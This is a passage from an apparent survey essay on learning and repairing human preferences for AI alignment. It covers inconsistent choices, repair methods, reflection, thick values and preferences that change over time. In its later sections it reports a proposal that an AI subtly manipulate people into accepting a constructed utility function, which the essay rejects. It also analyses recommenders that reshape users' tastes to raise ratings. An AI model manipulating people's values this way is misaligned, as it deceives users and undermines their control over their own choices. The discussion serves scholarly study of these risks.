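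| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 18 | 0 |
| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 10 | 2 |

This rule favours Y over X and Z over Y, because the difference in years is small in each pair, so the choice depends on the number of dependents. But it favours X over Z, because eight years is a large difference. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

Most interviewees nevertheless said they did, or tried to do, something close to giving each fact a weight and adding up the results, though they could only say which facts weighed more. A linear formula may therefore describe the method they were aiming for better than it describes their actual choices.

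In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built models that allow for some of these habits. The models first learn how a person simplifies each fact, for instance by applying a threshold or ignoring it, and then combine the simplified facts into a choice. On kidney decisions, they predicted people's choices as well as earlier models or better. A linear formula can still predict most choices while misdescribing how people reach them. The misdescription matters most for unusual patients, such as one with six dependents, because the formula keeps adding points for each dependent, which the person may never have intended.

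The heart formula mispredicted about a fifth of the clear answers, but nobody knows how many of its errors come from its mathematical form. Even a perfect formula would sometimes mispredict people who change their answers. Repeating the validation questions a week later would help to separate the two causes.

### Patients or outcomes

Unlike the kidney studies, which asked about patients, the heart study asked about the results of a whole system. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that questions about patients confuse means with ends. For lungs, the United States already uses a points system whose designers asked people to compare the importance of attributes such as blood type and distance. Someone might favour nearby patients because they expect fewer organs to spoil on the way, but a simulation can probably predict spoilage better than they can. If they state how much they care about years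 of life and fair access, a program can work out whether favouring nearby patients helps.

This argument is persuasive for distance and blood type, but less so for reasons about what a patient deserves. Some interviewees thought it fair to give priority to whoever had waited longest. Some would count a serious crime against a patient, while others thought it wrong to hold the past against anyone. None of these views is about the six outcomes in the heart study. A system could achieve excellent averages while repeatedly passing over the same patient, and a respondent who saw only the averages could not object to this.

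Questions about systems are also unfamiliar to most people. In the example at the start of this section, System B has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but performs 55 fewer transplants on patients from poor areas. The evidence on constructed preferences suggests that people's answers to such questions could depend on how the figures are presented. The survey showed both percentages and numbers of people, which probably helps, but it didn't test whether showing only one would change the weights.

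None of these studies asked the same people both kinds of question. Researchers could learn a person's weights for patients, simulate the resulting policy, and show the person its results. Someone who prioritized patients who had waited longest might then learn that more patients die under this rule, and would have to decide whether to change it or accept the extra deaths.

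## Making inconsistent preferences consistent

Someone whose preferences form a cycle, or change with the wording of a question, has no utility function to recover. A machine or adviser that needs one must ignore or change some of the person's choices. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several methods for doing this, which can produce different utility functions for the same person.

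### Keeping what choices never contradict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) offers the most cautious proposal. Under its rule, option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses each option when the other is available, the pair stays unranked.

Suppose Ben looks for work on two websites, one that lists salaries first and one that lists commuting times first. On each site he takes the best job still open, in the order shown:

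| Job | Salary | Daily commute | Ben's order, salary site | Ben's order, commute site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $70,000 | 90 minutes | 1 | 3 |
| B | $60,000 | 30 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| C | $55,000 | 10 minutes | 3 | 1 |
| D | $50,000 | 90 minutes | 4 | 4 |

The four jobs make six pairs. The rule ranks A, B and C above D, because Ben never takes D when one of them is available. It leaves the other three pairs unranked, because his choice in each pair reverses between the two sites. An adviser learns only that Ben should avoid D, the job with the lowest salary and the longest commute, which was already obvious.

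Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, a single mistaken choice can also leave two options unranked. Ben took the shorter commute in 44 of his 50 choices between two jobs with equal pay, but the rule doesn't rank the jobs because he chose the longer commute six times.

In return, the rule never overrules a choice. Bernheim and Rangel show that any criterion that ranks more pairs must overrule some choice. If an adviser ranked A above B, for example, Ben's choice of B on the commute site would count as wrong. Bernheim argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that defining welfare by choice avoids assumptions about people's underlying aims that may be impossible to check.

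The rule also can't produce a cycle, provided that the person sometimes chooses from all the options at once. Suppose the kidney interviewee, whose own rule favoured patient Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, sees all three patients together and picks Y. Z then no longer ranks above Y, because Y is sometimes chosen when Z is available. This leaves Y above X and X above Z, with Y and Z unranked. But any utility function that respects those two rankings must put Y above Z, which contradicts the interviewee's choice between Y and Z alone.

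Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, which set some choices aside so that more pairs can be ranked. If Ben had misread the commuting times on the second site, an economist could discard his choices there and rank all four jobs by his choices on the first. This is reasonable when there is independent evidence of a misreading. If Ben instead cares more about commuting when a website draws his attention to it, discarding either set of choices requires a judgement about which site shows him what matters.

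### What people would choose without error

Other economists are willing to overrule choices. Harsanyi thought that a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried to get closer to such preferences by experiment. They asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them which of their choices conflicted, and let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms tested. Benjamin and colleagues treat the reconsidered choices as a better guide to welfare than the students' first answers.

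Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to this whole approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent with stable preferences that don't depend on context, and that the person's psychology distorts those preferences. They see no good psychological grounds for believing that such an agent exists.

Removing a person's errors may not leave a single consistent preference. Suppose Ben takes fruit when a cafeteria puts the fruit in front and cake when it puts the cake in front. An economist might say that he really prefers one of them and that the display distracts him. But even if he knew everything about both foods, paid full attention and had perfect self-control, he might still want whichever he saw first. Being well informed and reasoning correctly don't require him to want the same dessert under both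 displays.

The objection applies most strongly to economists who use a model to infer the inner preferences. It applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which involves no claim about what Ben would choose if he made no errors.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned the argument's psychological premises and its conclusion that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences. Infante and colleagues replied the same year in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledging that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Another response accepts that true preferences sometimes depend on context and concludes that economists need to find out when they do. For example, if Ben enjoys whichever dessert he sees first, an adviser can respect that preference.

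Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which is how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification needs only structural rationality. An economist can then ask which preferences would fit together without supposing that a perfect reasoner inside Ben already has them. This answers the charge of inventing an inner agent. However, many coherent sets of preferences may be equally close to Ben's incoherent ones, and coherence alone doesn't favour any of them.

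### Letting people correct themselves

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied whether people regard inconsistent choices as mistakes. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw six axioms presented as rules, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. Participants decided whether to let each rule make choices for them or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. About 85% accepted a typical axiom, while only about 10% accepted its opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, take C over A".

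The researchers then asked participants 33 questions about lotteries, choosing questions on which people often break the axioms. Participants who had accepted an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. There were 468 conflicts:

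| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when a question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you pick A from three options, pick it from two of them | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that two lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
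| Take the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people changed their choices but still broke the rule, or changed the choices and dropped the rule as well.

Participants mostly treated cycles and changed answers as mistakes, which supports repairing such inconsistencies on their behalf, at least for small lotteries. They were much less willing to correct choices that broke independence. This does not clearly vindicate Allais, because they were even less willing to correct choices that broke dominance, the last rule in the table. They had accepted dominance more often than any other rule, and it is hard to think of a reason for breaking it. The three rules with the lowest rates of correction all involve combining lotteries or comparing them prize by prize, so participants may not have understood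 why their choices broke these rules.

Tiredness probably mattered too. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise a given axiom and 40% at their last, though this difference was not statistically significant. In another version of the experiment, where declining a rule cost $1 and people therefore had more conflicts to review, the share left alone rose from 33% to 65%.

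A follow-up with 500 people online gives more reason for caution about independence. When their choices broke the axiom, participants changed the choices in 31% of cases and dropped the axiom in 24%. But the figures were almost the same for people who had accepted the opposite of independence, at 31% and 22%. Some of them may have been confused, or willing to go along with any rule they had already picked. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. One would expect the opposite pattern if people came to recognise independence as a principle by thinking harder.

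Nielsen and Rehbeck don't conclude that violations of the axioms are mistakes in general. They also mention that someone might deliberately leave a conflict unresolved because they endorse a rule as a policy but still want an exception in one case.

### Making the fewest changes

When people can't or won't make their own preferences consistent, someone else could do it for them, changing as little as possible. niplav (2022), a pseudonymous writer, represents a person's preferences as a diagram with an arrow from each option to every option the person considers worse. A loop of arrows is a cycle in the preferences, and a missing arrow between two options means the person can't compare them. niplav's method checks every complete ranking of the options and picks the one that requires adding or deleting the fewest arrows.

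Often there isn't just one. There are six ways to rank the kidney interviewee's three patients:

| Repaired ranking, best first | Preferences kept | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Z, Y, X | Z over Y, Y over X | X over Z |
| Y, X, Z | Y over X, X over Z | Z over Y |
| X, Z, Y | X over Z, Z over Y | Y over X |
| X, Y, Z | X over Z | Y over X, Z over Y |
| Y, Z, X | Y over X | Z over Y, X over Z |
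| Z, X, Y | Z over Y | X over Z, Y over X |

The first three rankings each reverse one preference, so they are equally small changes. But each puts a different patient first, so the method can't determine who should get the kidney.

Missing preferences also cause ties. If someone prefers A to B and has no view about C, C could go at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. In niplav's larger example, a person has seven options, five of which form a loop, and 49 of the 5,040 possible rankings are equally good repairs. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav's fuller analysis, counts the smallest repairs for every possible pattern of arrows. Patterns with three options have 2.6 on average and those with five have 9.4. Only about 10% of the five-option patterns have a single best repair. These figures give equal weight to every pattern, including chaotic ones that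 few people would show, so real preferences may be easier to repair. Finding the smallest repair is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set of options.

A method called HodgeRank is much faster. It gives each option a score so that the differences between scores match the strengths of the person's preferences as closely as possible, measured by squared error. It always gives an answer, but if the three preferences in the kidney cycle are equally strong, all three patients get the same score.

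Now suppose the interviewee prefers X to Z by 4 points and holds the other two preferences by 1 point each. When every pair has been compared, an option's score is the total of its winning margins minus its losing margins, divided by the number of options. X gets (4 − 1)/3 = 1, Y gets (1 − 1)/3 = 0, and Z gets (1 − 4)/3 = −1. The resulting order X, Y, Z reverses two of the three preferences, so the method that counts changes would not have produced it. Whether one strong preference should override two weak ones depends on the person's values, but whoever chooses the method decides this without asking them.

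Both methods can also disturb preferences that were already consistent. Someone may rank fruit consistently and dairy products consistently but be inconsistent about food as a whole. Ideally, a repair would leave their ranking of fruit alone. In a random sample of patterns with ten options, HodgeRank preserved all the consistent parts in only 33%. With seven options, it did so in 64%, while the method that makes the fewest changes did so in 69% of a smaller sample.

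Even a perfect repair of this kind would give only a ranking. A utility function for lotteries also requires consistent preferences between them, and niplav found no satisfactory way to repair inconsistent ones. Weighted arrows can't represent some common inconsistencies in the preferences people report. More flexible descriptions can, but they don't include a method for repairing them.

More fundamentally, arrows leave out the person's reasons. The interviewee considered dependents only when the gap in years of life was less than five, as with the four-year gaps between X and Y and between Y and Z. If the interviewee lowered the threshold to four years, every gap would count as large and the order would be X, Y, Z. Changing this one number would remove the cycle but reverse two of the three preferences, so counting arrows makes the change look larger than it is.

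### Combining partial preferences

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda starts with partial preferences, which are judgements that are closer to reasons. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, within the person's own mental model of them. Examples are "I wish I were rich" and "I don't want to go down that alley, in case someone mugs me". Armstrong counts these mental comparisons as preferences by definition. This normative assumption lets the agenda get around the result that behaviour alone can't separate a person's rewards from their planner.

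The agenda proposes finding partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind, and giving each preference a weight for its strength. A program would group similar preferences together, extend them to situations the person hasn't considered, and add them up. People also have preferences about their preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. These would raise or lower the weights before the program adds up the preferences.

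Suppose Ben's desire for a cigarette has a weight of 3 and his desire to protect his health has a weight of 2. The sum favours smoking by 1. If he also wishes cravings had less influence over him, and this wish reduces the craving's weight by 2, the sum favours not smoking by 1. If the wish reduces it by only 0.5, the sum still favours smoking. The method therefore depends on measuring these weights accurately, and the evidence on elicitation gives little reason to expect that a few hypothetical questions could do that.

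In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong tried the procedure on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot dislikes seeing an egg move along a conveyor belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The procedure must score both, so by default it gives the two groups of outcomes the same average. An egg at the start of the belt then scores higher than one on the floor, although the robot has no such preference. Armstrong calls the resulting values "very odd". The robot also has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which removes these values, but a person might not happen to have a meta-preference that cancels a bad default.

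Cycles can enter this scheme too. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, another of Armstrong's posts, gives the example of someone who thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Each comparison between neighbouring cities may sound sensible, but the coast is a loop, so together the comparisons form a cycle.

Extending partial preferences to new situations may be the hardest step. One reader pointed out that someone can value positive conscious experiences without knowing how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system has them. The reader doubted that ordinary machine learning could supply a way to tell. Armstrong agreed that it could not do so yet, but thought the problem arose at an earlier stage, where the program works out what the person's concepts refer to.

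Armstrong aims to construct an adequate function and doesn't claim that it was in the person's head all along. Armstrong expects many constructions to avoid disaster because strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, would count heavily in any of them. This reasoning is plausible for extreme outcomes, but it helps less with Ben's cigarettes, where small differences in the weights reverse the advice.

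The person may also reject the result. Armstrong expects that people told "this is what you really prefer" will often answer "no!", partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. One suggested remedy is to involve them in constructing the utility function. Armstrong also suggests that if the function seemed safe, we might want an AI to subtly manipulate people towards accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. That objection seems right. Also, if the AI is allowed to change Ben until he agrees, his agreement is no longer evidence that it got his preferences right.

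### What a person would want after reflection

Many of these difficulties might disappear if the person could think for long enough. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The corresponding proposal for one person is to use the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

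This works best for mistakes of fact. Suppose Ann wants to date someone because she believes it would make her happy and respected. If she is wrong, better information will change her mind, and it probably won't matter much when she gets it. Armstrong's agenda handles the case the same way, by counting her wish to be happy and respected instead of her wish for the date.

Reflection on how to weigh one value against another may be more sensitive to order. Suppose the kidney interviewee reconsiders the three patients two at a time, keeping each verdict and making later ones fit. If they start with X and Y, then compare Y and Z, they will choose Y over X and Z over Y, so they must put Z above X and end with the ranking Z, Y, X. If they start with Y and Z, then compare X and Z, they will end with X, Z, Y. If they start with X and Z, then compare X and Y, they will end with Y, X, Z. These are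 the three smallest repairs from the table, and which one the interviewee reaches depends on the order of the questions.

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a related problem in the 1990s for theories that define a person's good as what they would want with full information. Someone who tries a quiet life after years in a city may find it dull, while someone who tries the quiet life first may find the city unbearable. The first experience changes how each person judges the second, even if neither is wrong about the facts. Armstrong similarly worries that if a person reflects for a very long time, their values may drift at random until they happen to stop changing.

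One reply is to keep only the conclusions that every reasonable order of reflection would reach. This applies Bernheim and Rangel's caution to imagined choices, and it leaves just as much undecided. In the kidney case, the three orders disagree about every pair of patients. Another reply is to let people choose how they reflect, for instance by starting with what matters most to them. That respects their own standards, but they may have to reflect before they know what matters most, and the order could affect that conclusion too.

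Reflection could still help the interviewee by turning up a new consideration. After seeing the cycle, they might ask why five years should be the dividing line and decide that four years of life are too many to set aside, which would rank the patients X, Y, Z. They might equally decide that even eight years matter less than a patient's dependents, which would rank them Z, Y, X. Both rankings are consistent, and the person could defend either. An adviser who needs an answer before the interviewee has reflected can't know which ranking the interviewee would reach, and a program that picks one makes part of the decision for them.

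## Whether preferences are the right measure of what people value

Suppose an interviewee who was asked which patients should receive a kidney settled on a consistent ranking, and a program learned it perfectly. The program could predict which patient the interviewee would choose in every case, but it could not explain why. Critics of utility functions argue that the reasons matter because they determine what a person would want if circumstances changed. Defenders reply that a detailed enough description of the outcomes can include the reasons.

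### Two donors

Ann and Ben each give $50 a month to a charity that works to stop torture. Reading about torture makes Ann ill, and she gives to feel better. Reading about it doesn't upset Ben, but he thinks torture is wrong and wants to help end it. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen called motives like Ann's "sympathy" and motives like Ben's "commitment". He distinguished both from narrow self-interest, such as giving only to impress an employer.

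Now suppose that a cheap news filter can hide every report of torture. These utilities fit the two donors, with costs as negative numbers:

| Option | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Give to the charity | −5 | −5 |
| Give nothing | −8 | −8 |
| Give nothing and buy the filter | −1 | −9 |

Before the filter went on sale, Ann and Ben both gave, for the same apparent gain. Afterwards, Ann bought it and stopped giving, while Ben ignored it and kept giving. A utility function fitted to their earlier donations would have been the same for both.

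Sen thought commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Ben's choice leaves him $50 a month poorer and no happier, so an economist who infers his welfare from his choices will get it wrong. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) also quotes Sen's view that choices alone can't show how common commitment is, and that researchers need introspection and discussion as well.

### One ranking or several

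Sen concluded that a single ranking can't represent a person's interests, moral views and choices at once. He called someone with one all-purpose ranking a "rational fool", and proposed that people also rank their rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who prefers lamb but wishes they liked vegetarian food more. That person may order the vegetarian dish because they would rather be someone who orders it.

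The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends the single ranking in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. He argues that economists use "preference" to mean a comparison that takes in everything the person considers relevant, duties as well as pleasures. If the diner orders the vegetarian dish after weighing everything, they prefer it. A ranking that left out moral commitments couldn't explain the choices of anyone who has them. Preferring something also doesn't mean expecting to benefit from it, since a voter can want a party to win while being sure that the result won't affect them.

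On this account, the table of donors does not conflict with utility theory. Ben scores the filter at −9 because of his commitment, and his ranking is as orderly as Ann's. But Hausman agrees with Sen about welfare and criticises attempts to define it by preferences. He also thinks economists need better theories of how people form preferences, and that an all-things-considered ranking is a poor tool for studying how people deliberate.

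Erik Angner objects in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. That may be true of an economist predicting next month's donations, because the first two rows of the table are enough for that. But someone designing an assistant for Ann and Ben needs the third row before the filter goes on sale, and therefore some account of where the numbers come from.

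### How people value things

Anderson (1995), in *Value in Ethics and Economics*, argues that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. Love, respect and admiration each have their own standards for what to notice, feel and do. People admire musicians for their skill and may admire a better musician more, but parents can love an infant whatever its qualities and don't want to exchange it for a more gifted one.

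A formula that adds up scores for a thing's qualities, like the one for Ben's jobs, suits admiration much better than love. Anderson also mentions an ugly, useless gift that someone treasures because a loved one gave it. No list of the gift's own features explains why the owner keeps it. One could add "a gift from a loved one" to the list, but whoever writes the list has to understand that relationship first.

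People also think they ought to have some of their desires. In Anderson's example, someone who wants to stop lingering on the telephone could just as well decide to be more relaxed about how they spend the evening. Someone with an ideal of integrity can't treat the desire to stand up for their beliefs as optional, and would think less of themselves if they lost it. The methods for repairing inconsistent preferences with the fewest changes make no distinction between these desires if dropping either one would remove the same number of contradictions.

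Anderson mainly argues against the theory that all goods are objects of a single attitude, such as desire or pleasure. Modern utility theory doesn't assume this, since its numbers represent only a ranking. Someone who loves a daughter and respects a colleague may still consistently rank every choice that affects them both. Her argument is stronger against treating the ranking as a full account of a person's values. An adviser who knew how much money Ann would accept for a gift from her friend still wouldn't know that selling it might insult the friend.

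### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply these criticisms to AI. They call preference a thin concept, because it records only that one option is better than another. Honesty, beauty and health are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing. A system that learns only the preferences people construct from judgements that use thick concepts may be unable to extend those preferences to new cases.

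Suppose Ben asks an assistant to draft a reference for a former employee and rejects every flattering version. He may find flattery tasteless, or he may think it dishonest. His rejections fit both explanations, but only the first implies that he would accept an exaggeration in plain words.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, then weighs those standards against each other as far as the situation allows, and then decides. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The first stage clearly ranks the two options on freedom and on security, but the second may not produce an overall ranking, as with Ann's choice between the army and the priesthood. A weighted sum also starts with separate standards,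 but it applies the same trade-off between them in every situation.

They also criticise reward functions, which score each step of a sequence separately. Whether handing over $20 keeps a promise depends on what someone said last week, so the reward can't reflect the promise unless the description of the present state includes it. A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem, but without further limits it can fit any behaviour, just as Shah's utility function fit the robot's twitching.

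Their description of the field has some support. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review on Google's research site. Most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The methods in those papers may still work, since preferences can be useful evidence about values that nobody has defined. Ahmed and colleagues also worry that the growing use of language models in place of human raters could close off other ways for people to contest the values in a system.

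Recent proposals try to record more than people's choices. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes work by Joe Edelman and colleagues in 2025 on "thick" models of value, which attach a justification to each value. Suppose a user spends four hours a night on an app. A thin model records that the user values the app, while a thick one would also need a reason why serving the wish to use it is good for the user, and "the app is addictive" wouldn't qualify. A thick model would also help with Ben's reference letter, because he could give honesty as his reason.

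Reasons can also be unreliable evidence. People may invent them after the fact, and the kidney interviewees changed their minds while explaining their reasons. Measuring whether a model has learned a value is also difficult. According to Li, a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues found that the design of surveys about language models' cultural values can make the models appear aligned.

### Values about things that may not exist

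John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about things in their own picture of the world, many of which they can't observe directly. Ann wants her friend to be happy, but she can observe only her friend's smiles and words. Statisticians would call the friend's happiness a latent variable, a hidden quantity that Ann infers from what she observes.

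If Ann maximises expected utility, she chooses the action with the highest value of

E[U(X)],

where X includes latent variables such as her friend's happiness and she calculates the expectation from her own model of the world. A machine that wants to help her will have a different model, perhaps one that describes brains in great detail. It must work out what in its model, if anything, corresponds to X. If it uses smiles instead, it will have a reason to produce smiles.

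Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to what a person values. Suppose Ann puts flowers on her grandmother's grave every month because she believes her grandmother's spirit enjoys them. If there are no spirits, a machine meant to serve Ann's values can't increase the spirit's enjoyment, and it can't correct her belief without also changing her values. Without the belief, she might come to value honouring her grandmother's memory, comforting the relatives who visit the grave, or nothing about the flowers at all. Her present utility function doesn't determine which of these should replace the spirit's enjoyment.

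This differs from an ordinary mistake of fact. If Ann buys roses because she wrongly believes her living grandmother likes them, the machine can find out which flowers her grandmother does like. Wentworth's argument also doesn't contradict the theorem about utility functions, since Ann's preferences may be consistent given her own model of the world. The difficulty is in transferring her utility function to a machine that models the world differently. Demski's proposal to define preferences over events instead of particles makes Ann's values easier to write down, but someone still has to work out which events in the machine's model correspond to hers.

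### When a choice changes the person who makes it

The discussion so far treats a person's values as fixed. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives becoming a parent as her main example. If Ann is deciding whether to adopt a child, she can't know what parenthood will be like for her, so she has trouble assigning it a utility. She also has to decide whether to use her present preferences or the ones she would have as a parent.

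Critics have good answers to the problem of ignorance. Someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling already knows a lot about looking after a child. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that such partial knowledge is often enough for a person to assign probabilities to how much they would like an experience, which is all that expected utility theory requires. Sarah Moss replies that statistics about other parents don't give a prospective parent knowledge of her own chances unless she can rule out belonging to some unusual group. But the theory doesn't require that knowledge.

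*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) points out that Paul's challenge is strongest against those who think utilities justify a choice, and weaker against those who treat them as a summary of preferences. Paul's own solution is for Ann to ask how much she values discovering what parenthood is like. According to Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, this value must hold whether the experience is good or bad. Curiosity seems an odd reason for Ann to adopt a child, since the child's welfare hardly depends on it.

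The change in preferences is harder to deal with. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Richard Pettigrew suggests that Ann treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves, and choose on behalf of the group. She must give some weight to her future selves because they will live with the result, and perhaps some to her past selves because of the sacrifices they made for her.

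Leave the past selves aside, and suppose that Ann now scores a child-free life at 60 and parenthood at 40. If she adopts, she will come to score parenthood at 90. If she doesn't, her scores will stay the same. With weight w on her present self and 1 − w on her future self, adopting is worth

40w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 50w.

Staying child-free is worth 60, so she should adopt if w is less than 0.6. Pettigrew accepts that his view allows a wide range of weights.

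The calculation also needs a common scale for the two selves, and as with Ann and Ben, their preferences alone don't provide one. If we halved the units for Ann the parent, the 90 would become 45, and with equal weights adopting would be worth only 42.5. Bad causes can also produce contented future selves. Suppose Ann scores a tedious job at 30, but a drug would make her score it at 100. With equal weights, taking the drug and the job would be worth 65, the same as adopting. Pettigrew could give very little weight to a self that a drug created, which seems right, but that requires judging which changes are acceptable, and the selves' utilities alone can't determine that.

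### Systems that change what people want

An AI system can cause such changes without anyone having chosen them. Suppose a recommender can show Ann either long articles or angry video clips for ten weeks. At present she rates a week of articles at 6 and a week of clips at 4. After one week of clips, her ratings change to 2 and 9. The totals depend on which ratings the system uses:

| Plan | Ratings she gives each week | Her present ratings throughout | Her ratings after the clips |
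|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks of articles | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Ten weeks of clips | 85 | 40 | 90 |

A recommender that maximises the total of Ann's weekly ratings will show her clips that change her tastes, because that produces the highest total. It can do this without any concept of manipulation. Ann would object to the clips now, but after ten weeks of watching them she would approve.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. Planning over a shorter period sometimes helps. A recommender that looked only one week ahead would show Ann the articles, because she rates them 6 and the clips 4. But if she had started by rating clips at 7, it would have shown her clips and changed her tastes by accident.

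They then compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each one either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious. Replacing the clips with piano lessons, which Ann finds tedious in the first week and loves afterwards, shows why. Every number in the table can stay the same, so a rule that uses only these numbers must treat the lessons and the clips alike, although most people would welcome the change from the lessons and resent the change from the clips. If a plan needs the approval of both present and future Ann, the system can't offer her the lessons or the clips.

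Governments face the same difficulty with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it by their own standards. Pettigrew discusses an objection from Paul and Sunstein that people may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that preferences also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A system that satisfies these preferences may help keep people in those surroundings.

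### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences should be treated as evidence of people's values, and that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles. They think developers already apply such standards to some extent. When raters compare a chatbot's answers, the instructions usually ask which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater can judge an answer helpful without personally wanting it, so the ratings reflect a standard for assistants more than the rater's own preferences.

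They suggest modeling a general-purpose assistant on the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants and explains hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It puts the person's deeper values ahead of a passing request, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. This gives a reason to treat the clips and the piano lessons differently. The assistant could arrange lessons if Ann asked for them, but it shouldn't secretly change her tastes to raise its ratings.

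An assistant with a separate reward for each task could still have a bad incentive. If it receives a reward of 10 for proofreading and 4 for a tax return, and maximises its total, it would gain by persuading Ben to ask for more proofreading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system preferences only between outcomes with the same sequence of tasks. It would try to do each task well but, by design, would have no preference about which task came next. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems.

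"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that when a system affects many people, those people should negotiate its standards, rather than have it maximise a total of everyone's preferences. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, for example, but the negotiated standard could let copyright holders veto this. People who disagree about what makes a good life may still agree on rules like this. The approach also doesn't depend on one developer being willing and able to serve all of humanity impartially.

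The proposal doesn't remove the need for trade-offs. An assistant that must be both helpful and harmless will sometimes have to trade some of one for the other, and developers who train it with a reward model will again use a single score. A role can also be objectionable in itself. A system could be an excellent debt collector by the standards of the trade and still treat debtors cruelly, unless the debtors had a say in those standards. Li describes a 2024 study by Bergman and colleagues in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' rules. Li also warns that groups without the means to organise may lose out when the standards depend on public participation.

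Even so, role-based standards have a practical advantage over a utility function, because people can more easily object to them. A debtor can object to a rule that lets debt collectors call at midnight much more easily than to a weight inside a neural network.

### Putting the reasons into the outcomes

Defenders of utility functions can answer most of these objections by including what people care about in the description of the outcomes. If Ben cares about stopping torture and Ann cares about her own distress, both belong in the description. If Ann minds how her tastes change, "she came to love clips because a recommender manipulated her" and "she came to love the piano because she chose to learn it" are different outcomes, and she can give them different utilities. Broome and Dreier would both allow this, since Ann cares about the difference and is rational to do so.

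The answer is logically sound but hard to put into practice. A system can give manipulation a low utility only if it can recognise manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues found no simple definition that separates good influence from bad. The number of descriptions to evaluate also grows quickly. If ten yes-or-no facts about how an outcome came about might matter, each outcome has 1,024 versions. A simple rule for combining the facts would keep this manageable, but the objections from reasons and commitments give grounds to doubt that one simple rule fits every situation.

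Some commitments also depend on when a person chooses. Suppose Ben has made too many promises and must let down either one person on Monday or two people on Tuesday. On Sunday, he would rather let down the one on Monday. But when Monday comes and that person is waiting, he thinks he owes it to them to keep his word, even though this means letting down two people the next day. No utility function over these two outcomes fits both preferences. He might pay on Sunday to rearrange his week and pay again on Monday to change it back, making him a victim of a money pump.

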